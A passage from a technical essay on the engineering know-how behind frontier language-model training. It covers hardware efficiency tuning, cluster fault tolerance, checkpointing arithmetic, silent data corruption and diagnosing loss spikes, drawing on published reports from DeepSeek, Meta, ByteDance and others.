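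| Chips waited for the router's decisions before exchanging tokens | Ran the shared expert during the wait | Useful work in place of idle time |
| Adam's data took up too much chip memory | Moved the data to the host computers and fetched each part just before its update | Room for larger pieces of work and less repeated computation |
| The gradient step of the attention layers mostly moved data | Rewrote the kernel to handle neighbouring tokens together | 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast |
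| The activation function ran as a long chain of small kernels | Wrote one kernel to replace each chain | 8.9 times as fast going forward, 3.3 times going back |
| The code converted numbers to four bytes too early | Kept two-byte numbers in memory and converted them inside the chip | Conversion time down from 413 to 14 milliseconds in a profiled step |

Together the changes raised MFU to 34.22%, which is 2.93 times the starting figure.

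The last two rows show how little of this anyone could have learned from the weights. The early conversion came from a single call in the Python code. It was mathematically harmless, but it doubled the data the chip had to move in a part of the model where moving data was already the bottleneck. The activation function was slow because DeepSeek had capped its values to keep training stable, and the standard software on the Ascend chips turned that cap into a series of comparisons, conversions and copies.

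DeepSeek had run into much the same problem. According to its report, V4's architecture would have produced hundreds of small operations, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote combined kernels to replace most of them. The Shenzhen team could learn from the report what kind of fix was likely to work, but it still had to find the slow spots on its own chips and write the kernels for them.

### What the difference costs

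For a run of fixed size, the number of chip-days depends on MFU in a simple way:

$$\text{chip-days} = \frac{6ND}{\text{MFU} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times 86{,}400}$$

Take the $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, and an imaginary chip with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| MFU | Chip-days | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
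| 11.67% | about 962,000 | 96 days |
| 34.22% | about 328,000 | 33 days |

A lab stuck at the lower figure would need more than 29,000 chips to finish as soon as a lab with 10,000 chips at the higher one. Every experiment of this kind that it ran before the main run would be just as inefficient, so it would also learn more slowly.

These figures assume that the Shenzhen team's efficiency would carry over to a full, uninterrupted pretraining run, which nobody has shown. The team did only post-training, and the long stability test it reports ran for 800 steps on 128 chips with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting figure also comes from recipes not yet tuned for this model, and no serious lab would begin a months-long run without tuning them first. The factor of 2.93 is better read as the gain from tuning than as a lasting penalty for a newcomer.

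Huawei, which makes the chips, was on the team, so the case is also an imperfect test of how a newcomer would do. Huawei's involvement probably made the repairs quicker, but it makes the low starting point more striking, since even Huawei's open software had not been ready for DeepSeek's new architecture.

However, hardly any of this knowledge was tacit in the strong sense. Profiling tools showed where the time went, and the team explained its fixes in print. It has released configuration files and plans to release the optimized kernels too, so the next team with the same chips and a similar model should start from a much better position. Teams with Nvidia chips already have this advantage, because engineers have been publishing CUDA kernels for years. Most of their remaining work is on whatever is new about their own models. This fits the prediction that skill gets built into instruments,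 with the newest methods added last.

### DeepSeek's own move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek is an experienced lab, so its dealings with Huawei bear instead on whether a lab's experience carries over to unfamiliar chips. Only part of what happened is on the record.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek announced a partnership with Huawei to develop programming tools for Ascend chips and said it was making the tools open source (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists six packages that gained Ascend support, including the kernel-writing language TileLang and DeepSeek's libraries for matrix multiplication and expert-parallel communication. Some of the software that the Shenzhen team had lacked a few months earlier was now free to download.

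Shan and Patel argue that neither company could manage this alone, because Huawei has no frontier lab to prove that its chips can train or run leading models, and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power its models need. The companies haven't announced any of this, but the analysis fits what happened in Shenzhen, where the repairs took detailed knowledge of both the model and the chip.

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, had failed to complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. If the report is right, it is strong evidence that experience with one kind of chip does not transfer easily to another, and that help from the chip's maker is not always enough. But it is unclear from the report how much of the trouble came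 from immature software, which more work can fix, and how much came from the chips themselves.

DeepSeek may now also be helping to shape Huawei's future Ascend chips, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* (October 2026). The expert-width calculation shows why both companies might want this. If DeepSeek knows a future chip's bandwidth, it can choose the width of its experts to match, and Huawei can avoid devoting chip area to bandwidth that DeepSeek's models would not use.

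DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. The newspaper also noted that DeepSeek had so far used Ascend chips mainly to run finished models. Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip. A successful run would show that an experienced lab can switch to different chips after a year or two of joint work with the chips' maker. It would be much weaker evidence that a lab with only the published tools could do the same.

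## Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together

Large training runs stop often, and even well-tuned software makes no progress while a run is down. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, the kind of chip most labs use for training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the run stopped 466 times in one 54-day stretch. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

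Meta still kept its effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which training makes progress, above 90%. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, because software handled the other interruptions. Anyone can download the weights from this run, but the system that kept it going isn't available to download.

### Why one failed chip stops the others

In synchronous training, the usual method, no chip can update its weights until the chips have finished exchanging gradients. If one chip stops sending data, the chips that need that data have to wait, and so do the chips that depend on them. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a stall can spread through a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

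When a chip drops out, every chip in an ordinary setup has to stop, reconnect and go back to the last checkpoint. This is because the missing chip usually holds a part of the model that its group needs, and the standard communication software fixes the list of participants when the job starts.

Because the chips all stop at once, it can be hard to tell which one failed. In one case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a GPU became defective and every chip got stuck at almost the same moment. No machine reported an error. The job failed ten minutes later, when the communication software reached its time limit. The first tests found nothing, and engineers reproduced the fault only by training a small model on several machines for more than six hours.

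Chips and network links can also slow down without failing. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, note that a link can run slowly for hours without setting off an alarm, and in a synchronous run everything else slows down to match.

### From the failure to the restart

First, a person or a program has to notice the failure. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that this takes about a minute if there is a clear error message. A silent hang can take much longer to notice, because the standard software may wait ten minutes to an hour before it times out.

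Engineers then have to find the faulty machine. This took ByteDance 2 to 15 minutes when there was a clear error message, but one hang took engineers more than an hour and a half. Meta has automated much of the search. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects records from every GPU, works out which chips are waiting for which others, and follows the chain back to the one holding up the rest. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

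Then the run needs a replacement machine. Meta's simplest method was to hand back all the GPUs and request a new set, which could take five minutes. Keeping a few spare machines ready saves most of that time.

All the chips then have to reconnect and load the checkpoint. Setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's own faster version of the software. The first step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, partly because the software has to compile code and prepare the next batches of data.

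Finally, the run repeats whatever work it had done since the last checkpoint.

### How often to save

Saving more often means less repeated work, but each save can also hold up the training. Let $w$ be the time it takes to write a checkpoint, $M$ the average time between failures and $\tau$ the time between checkpoints. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost is roughly

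$$\frac{w}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

This is smallest when

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{2wM}$$

which engineers call the Young–Daly formula. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, supply realistic numbers from two Meta research clusters. Writing a checkpoint took about five minutes, and they projected that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours, or 108 minutes. The best interval is then

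$$\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 108} \approx 33 \text{ minutes}$$

Even at this interval, the job would lose about 30% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. If each save paused training for only ten seconds, the best interval would be six minutes and the loss would drop below 6%.

ByteDance has gone further with ByteRobust, a system that copies the training state into ordinary computer memory while the GPUs keep working. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for at most 0.04 seconds, so the run could save after every step and lose less than 1% of its speed. ByteRobust also sends a second copy of each chip's state to a machine outside the groups that chip works with, so engineers can remove a whole group without losing the backup. *SCOUT* (2026), a study of how to locate failures, points out that once saving is this fast, most of the remaining delay comes from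 diagnosis.

### The arithmetic at 100,000 GPUs

A later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, the job used about 4,000 servers and was interrupted about nine times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. It lost only 3% to 5% of its time.

At the same rate, 98,000 GPUs would have about 28 interruptions a day, or one every 51 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes and do not explain the difference. They call their figure an estimate in one place and attribute it to production data in another.

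The 18-minute figure may come from one of the research clusters. That cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, and at that rate the 98,304 GPUs in Meta's largest test would have a failure almost exactly every 18 minutes. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the figure is based on an older cluster with an earlier generation of chips.

The interval matters a great deal, because restarting all 98,000 GPUs takes about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the effective training time is

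$$\frac{18-10}{18} \approx 44\%$$

The true figure would be lower still, because this calculation ignores repeated work.

Meta's solution is to restart only part of the cluster. In its test, the 98,304 GPUs held 12 data-parallel copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over 8,192 GPUs. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts, while the other 11 drop it from the gradient exchange and keep training.

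The restarted replica then has to catch up while the others keep training. If they are on step 100, it copies their state from the end of step 99 and contributes a gradient of zero to step 100. All 12 replicas then apply the same total gradient, so they finish the step with identical weights.

Salpekar and colleagues assume that the whole run stalls for three minutes per failure and that 11 of the 12 replicas work during the other seven minutes of the recovery. That gives

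$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

The published formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, apparently a misprint, since only 11/12 gives 80%. The same calculation with a failure every 51 minutes makes the improvement look much smaller.

| Time between failures | Restart everything | Restart one replica |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 51 minutes | 80% | 93% |

The three-minute figure for the stall is also partly a forecast. Meta ran the full-size test only once, and training stalled for about three minutes when a replica failed and for about another 100 seconds when it came back. Engineers traced 90 seconds of the first stall to two problems they believed they had solved, but they had not yet repeated the test. With the stalls they measured, effective training time would be about 72% at the 18-minute interval.

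One of the two problems came from an earlier fix. During the Llama 3 run, Meta found that thousands of GPUs pausing together could change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. By the larger test, it had a system to smooth out these swings, but the system added 45 seconds to the stall.

### What breaks

Meta has published the causes of unexpected interruptions for both the Llama 3 run and the later job on 32,000 GPUs.

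| Cause | Llama 3, 16,000 GPUs | Later job, 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Communication time limit reached | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Faulty GPU computation | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Operating system fault | Not listed | 39 (6%) |
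| System reboot | Not listed | 38 (6%) |
| Wrong or invalid numbers | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Everything else | 62 (15%) | 20 (3%) |

The overall rate of interruptions fell from about 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in faulty GPUs to work on specific kinds of failure and to aggressive removal of malfunctioning GPUs. New problems also appeared, including a firmware bug that prevented some drives from saving data. A newcomer who prepared for the failures in the first column would not have been ready for the ones that occurred a couple of years later.

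### Chips that get the answer wrong

The hardest failures to find are those that don't stop the training run. In silent data corruption, faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Causes include manufacturing defects that tests missed and chip wear. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that error-correcting memory doesn't solve this, because it checks stored data and can't catch a mistake in the arithmetic.

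They deliberately introduced such mistakes while training small models. Some produced invalid numbers or a sudden jump in the loss, which can also happen for reasons unrelated to hardware. Others changed the weights without visibly affecting the loss. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent chip defects in 7,664 training runs. Rare errors did little harm, but errors in certain circuits and number formats could ruin a run even at moderate rates.

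In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, all 37 interruptions from wrong or invalid numbers came from seven servers. Finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers used the position of those weights in the model to find the server that held them. Meta also built a tool that runs the same training on a server several times and checks whether the results match.

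ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults. A bad machine may also behave normally when engineers test it alone, so ByteDance reruns a smaller version of the real job on groups of machines. Suppose engineers test 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, in groups of four neighbours, and the group 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines so that each group's numbers are six apart, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. This points to machine 13, the only one in both failed groups.

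Silent data corruption matters far more on large clusters. In 2024 Kokolis and colleagues reported that it rarely led to complaints from researchers on Meta's research clusters, where the largest jobs used about 4,000 GPUs.

### Removing suspects before finding the cause

ByteRobust reached an effective training time of up to 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. Across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs in a three-month period, about 72% of interruptions were explicit failures, with an error message or another clear sign of what was wrong. Another 11% were implicit failures, such as silent hangs, slowdowns and invalid numbers. In the other 17%, people stopped the job to change the code or data.

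ByteRobust's central rule is to isolate suspect machines quickly and look for the exact cause later. When a job hangs, it compares what the program is doing on every machine. Most machines will be stuck at the same point, so it treats those as healthy. It then looks for a group that contains all the exceptions and removes the entire group. In a 9,600-GPU job, this typically means removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Leaving the healthy ones idle for a while wastes much less machine time than keeping 1,200 machines waiting.

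In one such case, ByteRobust removed six machines and restarted the job with spares. Engineers then tested the six for several days before finding that two of them had defective GPUs. If they had looked for the cause before restarting, the whole cluster might have sat idle for days.

If no machine is clearly suspect, ByteRobust tries simpler remedies before the grouped reruns. It runs standard tests, restarts the job in case the fault was temporary, and goes back to an earlier version of the code if the job fails again. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine that a live check had flagged fixed about a third of failures, restarting fixed 23%, and going back to older code fixed 9%. Just over 1% needed the grouped reruns.

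ByteDance also expects engineers to make mistakes. Its teams keep improving the software during a run, and ByteRobust holds back non-urgent changes until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. Over the three-month run, these changes made the training software about 1.25 times as efficient. New code can also introduce faults. The three-month run, which used a conventional model, had 175 interruptions, while a mixture-of-experts run on the same cluster had 125 in a single month. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the many custom optimizations that the mixture-of-experts model needed.

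### What a newcomer can learn from the papers

A good engineering team could build much of this from the published papers. They describe the catch-up method, where to place backups and the order in which to try remedies, so a newcomer can skip several dead ends. The main parts of ByteRobust total only about 40,000 lines of code, although they rely on ByteDance's internal scheduling system. Some useful tools are public, such as the recorder in the PyTorch training software that Meta used to diagnose hangs.

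The papers can't give a newcomer the failure history of its own machines. ByteRobust, for example, uses past failure rates to decide how many spare machines to keep, which came to four for a job on 1,024 machines. Kokolis and colleagues used 28 days of records to help find "lemon nodes", servers that keep failing without tripping the usual checks. They found 40, and removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. Stealing Meta's list of bad servers wouldn't help, because the thief's own cluster would have different ones.

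Some of this experience can be written down. Before Meta automated the search for unreliable servers, its researchers avoided certain servers because of past trouble, but Kokolis and colleagues found no strong correlation between the servers they avoided and those that failed. Server records were a better guide, and a newcomer can start collecting them on the first day. Collecting enough of them still takes time, because failures on any one server are rare and the pattern keeps changing. On one of Meta's clusters, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day within a year.

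Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how a less experienced group fared. Between August and December 2025, five organisations, including the South Korean AI company Upstage, Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier VAST Data, worked together to train a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Lablup, which provided the cluster-management software, knew the Llama 3 figures and ByteDance's earlier work on finding faulty machines. The group still ran into a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. At one point, the data took more than eight hours to load before training could begin.

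Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times the operators excluded a server from a job. Some of these were merely slow, and the operators noticed only by comparing the speed of different sessions, because they had no tool that measured each training step. Automatic restarts eventually got the job running again in 4 of 12 cases, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. These are small numbers from one cluster, but Meta did much better, with three major manual interventions in 54 days on a cluster more than 30 times as large.

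The case also shows that a newcomer can get some of the experience it lacks from its suppliers. According to Lablup, no single team could have traced the storage problem, and having the chip and storage suppliers in the same group made it possible to find the cause.

Smaller clusters are also much easier to keep running. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 2,000 GPUs would stop only about once every 42 hours. The team that trained the Salamandra models, the largest of which has 40 billion parameters, resubmitted the job by hand after each failure, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes the resulting delay as slight. A newcomer can therefore start with a small cluster and simple tools, then build up records and staff as the cluster grows, but this takes time, and some faults will appear only on larger clusters.

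## Finding out why a training run goes wrong

A training run can also fail even when every machine works. The data, the code or the settings can spoil it, alone or in combination. Engineers have to work out the cause, often from a few curves on a screen, while the cluster keeps costing money.

### What goes wrong on working machines

The best-known symptom is the loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, gives unusually full records of spikes in six models. The MBZUAI team compared the loss $y_t$ at each step with its recent median $m_t$ and counted a spike whenever

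$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t} > 5$$

Here $\text{MAD}_t$ is the typical distance of recent losses from the median, so $z_t$ measures how many normal fluctuations a step's loss is above the baseline. The largest model, with 375 billion weights, had 376 spike episodes in 450,000 steps, including those in stretches of training that the team later threw away. Many lasted only a few steps and did no visible harm. In one of the bad ones, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

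Growing attention scores are a common cause of unstable training. An attention layer compares two tokens by multiplying a list of numbers for one (the query) by a list for the other (the key), and the resulting score determines how strongly one token influences the other. If the weights that produce queries and keys keep growing, the scores can grow until training becomes unstable.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may come to favour a few experts, so the others learn little. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a model with 11 billion active weights, reports that experts could also "die" while the router's statistics still looked healthy.

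Low-precision arithmetic causes problems that develop more slowly. Most training software uses two-byte numbers to save time, and in the usual format, bfloat16, values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. Suppose the model's last layer gives two possible next tokens scores of 1 and 2, which makes the second 2.7 times as likely. Adding 1,000 to both scores should leave their relative likelihood unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. But 1,001 and 1,002 both round to 1,000, so the two tokens become equally likely.

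*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind of delayed collapse to rounding errors that grow as the Adam optimizer slowly pushes the average score away from zero. Some runs looked healthy for most of training, then got steadily worse and never recovered. Lower precision made the collapse happen earlier, and using four-byte numbers in the last layer alone prevented it. The experiments provoked the collapse in small models with high learning rates (large step sizes), so it may appear much later in a frontier run, or not at all.

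Some bugs produce no odd loss curve whatsoever, and the model simply learns less than it should.

### How Hugging Face traced a bug in SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a bug in detail. The company, which hosts and trains open models, was training SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, on 384 GPUs. For two days the loss fell smoothly and test scores rose. But after about a trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3 with saved checkpoints of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion weights. The new model scored worse than the old one had at the same point, despite its larger size and better data.

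The team considered hardware an unlikely cause, since nothing in the logs looked wrong. The data mixture and the architecture changes had each done well in small test runs. That left a few differences in the training code. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which split SmolLM3's weight matrices between two GPUs, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one.

To test this, the team trained a 1.7-billion-weight model twice with SmolLM3's setup, once split across two GPUs and once unsplit. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores throughout. The team then compared the weights and found the mistake. Both GPUs generated their random starting weights from the same seed, the number that fixes a random sequence, so the two halves of the model started out correlated. The team fixed this by adding each GPU's number to the seed, after which the two versions matched.

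The earlier test runs with three billion weights had also used tensor parallelism, and their results had made sense. The bug had probably affected them all equally, so comparing them with each other couldn't reveal it.

Hugging Face found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, but it had affected the initial weights, so every checkpoint was flawed. The team restarted from the beginning, discarding a trillion tokens of training out of a planned 11 trillion. It judged that continuing would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

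### Skip the data, go back or change the settings

Loss spikes usually leave more options.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | The loss recovers within a few steps | The spike may be the start of a collapse |
| Skip some data | One batch is clearly bad | Does not help if the model itself has become fragile |
| Return to a checkpoint | The weights or optimizer averages are damaged | Repeats work, and the spike may come back |
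| Change the settings | Spikes keep coming back | May slow learning or cause new trouble |
| Start again | The fault was there from the first step | Loses all the work so far |

In 2022 engineers chose among these mostly by trial and error. *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes, describes how Google saw about 20 spikes while training its PaLM model. Each time, Google went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. Meta's logbook for its 2022 model OPT-175B records similar trouble, which engineers handled by lowering the learning rate before restarting. In 2023, in a paper on small-scale proxies for training instabilities, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the instabilities of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate, so the problems could be studied with less compute.

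Later evidence suggests that bad data is seldom the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, they only postponed the next spike. MBZUAI trained its 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight models on the same batches in the same order, but the smaller model had 509 spike episodes and the larger one had 105.

One stretch of the 375-billion-weight run shows how hard it can be to choose how far back to restart. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the run restarted from step 199,500. Five of the next six attempts to reach step 199,538 produced a spike within a few steps of it. The team then went back to step 196,000, repeating nearly 120 billion tokens of training, and the run got past that point. But new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run restarted more than forty times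 from step 200,500 before a return to step 200,000 got it past them.

Most of those restarts were probably automatic. The monitoring software checks the loss every half hour and goes back to a checkpoint if the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten steps in a row and 1.2 for at least one. It can reuse the same checkpoint without limit. *K2-Horizon* says this is deliberate, because repeated failures draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint, and the engineer then decides how far back to go.

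### Why exact repetition helps

If a spike disappears on the second attempt, it is hard to find out why with ordinary training software, because two runs with the same data and settings give slightly different results.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, rounding removes each 4 and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the answer is 1,010. Parts of a GPU often add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Over thousands of steps, these small differences can grow into noticeably different weights.

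A loss spike that disappears when the same steps are rerun may have come from a faulty chip, or the second attempt may just have rounded differently. If the run is deterministic, meaning that it repeats bit for bit, engineers can tell these causes apart by rerunning the steps on other machines. A different result points to faulty hardware or a bug that depends on timing. If the result is identical, it points to the data, the code or the settings, which engineers can then change one at a time, for example by replacing a batch or using more precise numbers.

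DeepSeek built this property into the kernels for V4, as *DeepSeek-V4* explains. Three places needed special care:

- When computing gradients for attention, each processor within a chip now adds up its own total in separate memory. A final step combines the totals in a fixed order.
- Chips used to compete for positions in a shared memory area when sending back gradients for the experts. DeepSeek now fixes the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sender its own area.
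- One matrix multiplication has so few outputs that the chip must split each sum into parts to stay busy. The kernel stores the parts separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

DeepSeek also made each token's result independent of its position in the batch. To do this, it had to give up Nvidia's standard matrix library and some common ways of splitting work. Running without them would have been slower, so its engineers wrote replacements that are about as fast in most cases. Meta repeats test runs to catch silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues switch off attention optimizations and automatic tuning for those runs, but this doesn't make the main run repeatable.

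### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

OpenAI described an intermittent fault of this kind in a 2025 discussion of how it trained GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes one of the speakers on a crash that occurred once every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss." OpenAI mostly used its own kernels, but in a few unimportant places its code fell back on standard PyTorch functions. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* attributes the problem to a fault involving one of these functions, `torch.sum`, which adds up numbers. It describes silent wrong answers that took a lot of work to isolate, whereas the passage Lockwood quotes is about crashes, and both may have occurred.

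A rare, irregular failure looks a lot like bad hardware. OpenAI had built systems to distinguish faulty chips from corrupted data, programming errors and bugs that depend on timing. But according to the speaker, the lesson was to keep working on a problem that the team could have ignored.

### QK-Clip and the side effects of a new optimizer

Muon, the optimizer that replaced Adam for most of DeepSeek-V4's weights, helps a model learn more from each token, but it has also caused a series of new faults. The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into one before training its trillion-weight model. In a test with a smaller model, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to spikes. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that existing remedies did not work because capping the scores still lets the underlying query-key products grow, and a common method of normalizing queries and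 keys was incompatible with the model's memory-saving form of attention.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights themselves. An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel. After each optimizer step, the software looks at the largest score $S$ in each head. If $S$ is above a limit $\tau$, it rescales that head's query and key weights, in the simplest case by

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{S}, \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_k$$

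A score is a product of a query and a key, so it is multiplied by the full factor $\gamma$. Moonshot set the limit at 100. If a head's largest score is 400, then $\gamma$ is a quarter, the software halves both sets of weights, and the score returns to 100. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of heads needed this correction at least once. After that none did, and the run finished 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

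Anyone can now write QK-Clip in a few lines of code, but it doesn't work unchanged in every model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using it in a model whose heads share keys. In early experiments, the rule shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until the weights approached zero. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip for V4, because the model's architecture let the company normalize queries and keys directly.

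Developers have also had different experiences with Muon's rounding errors. Reduced precision occasionally made one of Muon's calculations blow up during the training of *Step 3.5 Flash*, while DeepSeek found its own version of the same calculation stable with two-byte numbers. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes another side effect.

### DeepSeek-V4's remedies, and a missing explanation

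DeepSeek's worst training instabilities came from the model's expert layers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the loss spikes came back. Engineers noticed that the spikes always accompanied extreme values in those layers, and that the router seemed to make those values worse.

They adopted two remedies. The first limits the two inputs to each expert's activation function, keeping one between −10 and 10 and the other at or below 10. This is the cap that later ran so slowly on the Shenzhen team's Huawei chips.

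The second, called Anticipatory Routing, chooses the experts for step $t$ with the weights from an earlier step, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$, and does everything else with the current weights $\theta_t$. The delay is meant to break a cycle in which routing and extreme values make each other worse. Anticipatory Routing makes training about 20% slower, so the software turns it on only when a spike occurs. The run then goes back a short way, trains in this mode for a while, and returns to normal.

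DeepSeek admits that it cannot fully explain in theory why either remedy works. Its account of Anticipatory Routing also leaves out how long the delay is and how long the special mode lasts. Another team could find workable values by experiment, but without a theory it would have little basis for predicting whether the method would work on a different model.

### Attempts to predict trouble

Detecting trouble early would save a lot of repeated work, but the usual measurements give little warning. The MBZUAI team looked at the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. In the small models studied in *MSign* (2026), gradients also exploded just before each collapse.

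More specialised measurements can detect a problem earlier. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately degraded the attention arithmetic in a model with eight billion weights. They tracked the pattern of recent weight changes instead of the weights themselves. In one run, the pattern became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss started to rise.

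A measurement that helps detect one fault may be useless for another. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026), a small model had 23 spikes while learning a kind of addition. Several simple statistics of the loss gave warning of all 23, but the largest attention score, which mattered so much for Kimi K2, gave warning of only four.

Warning thresholds do not transfer easily from one model to another either. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly routers in finished models spread their preferences over the experts. Evenness was 94% of the maximum in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and about 50% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models work, so a newcomer who saw 50% in its own run could not tell from published models whether to worry.

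### Can a newcomer learn this from documents?

Much of this skill can arguably be written down. Almost every problem above turned out to have an explanation that fits in a paragraph, and the fixes spread quickly. Motif's developers were adapting QK-Clip about a year after Moonshot published it. The MBZUAI team has released 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs, so newcomers can study real spikes and compare their own models with known ones at the same stage. That kind of comparison exposed the SmolLM3 bug.

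Judgment is harder to publish. The limits of 0.97 and 1.2 in the MBZUAI monitor are useless for a model with a different normal loss, and no rule determines how far back to go. One of the OpenAI speakers estimated that about half of the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine. Experience can also shorten the search. Earlier in the SmolLM3 project, an unusually noisy loss curve reminded the Hugging Face team of a shuffling bug from years before. They checked the new data-loading code and found that one long, poor file could fill a whole batch.

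This looks more like the stage Collins describes, in which a developing science keeps producing things that nobody understands yet, than like knowledge that nobody could put into words. Even an experienced team cannot rely on its last run to predict the next. In MBZUAI's previous model, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. For K2-Horizon the team kept the learning rate at its peak for longer, and in the six runs that did so, only 43% to 67% of spikes came that early. Smaller runs were not a reliable guide to the largest one either. Four of the five smaller models went back to an earlier checkpoint at most 1.2 times per 100,000 steps, compared with 13.8 times in the first phase of the largest model.

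A newcomer can avoid many of these faults by being cautious. Hugging Face notes that small models with conservative learning rates and good data rarely have loss spikes. But Muon, very sparse experts and low-precision arithmetic are popular because they get more out of the same chips, so a team that avoids them needs more computing power to get the same result.

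## Turning raw text into training data

Poor training data, like the SmolLM3 bug, can weaken a model without disturbing the loss curve.

Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies often treat their methods for processing this text as trade secrets.

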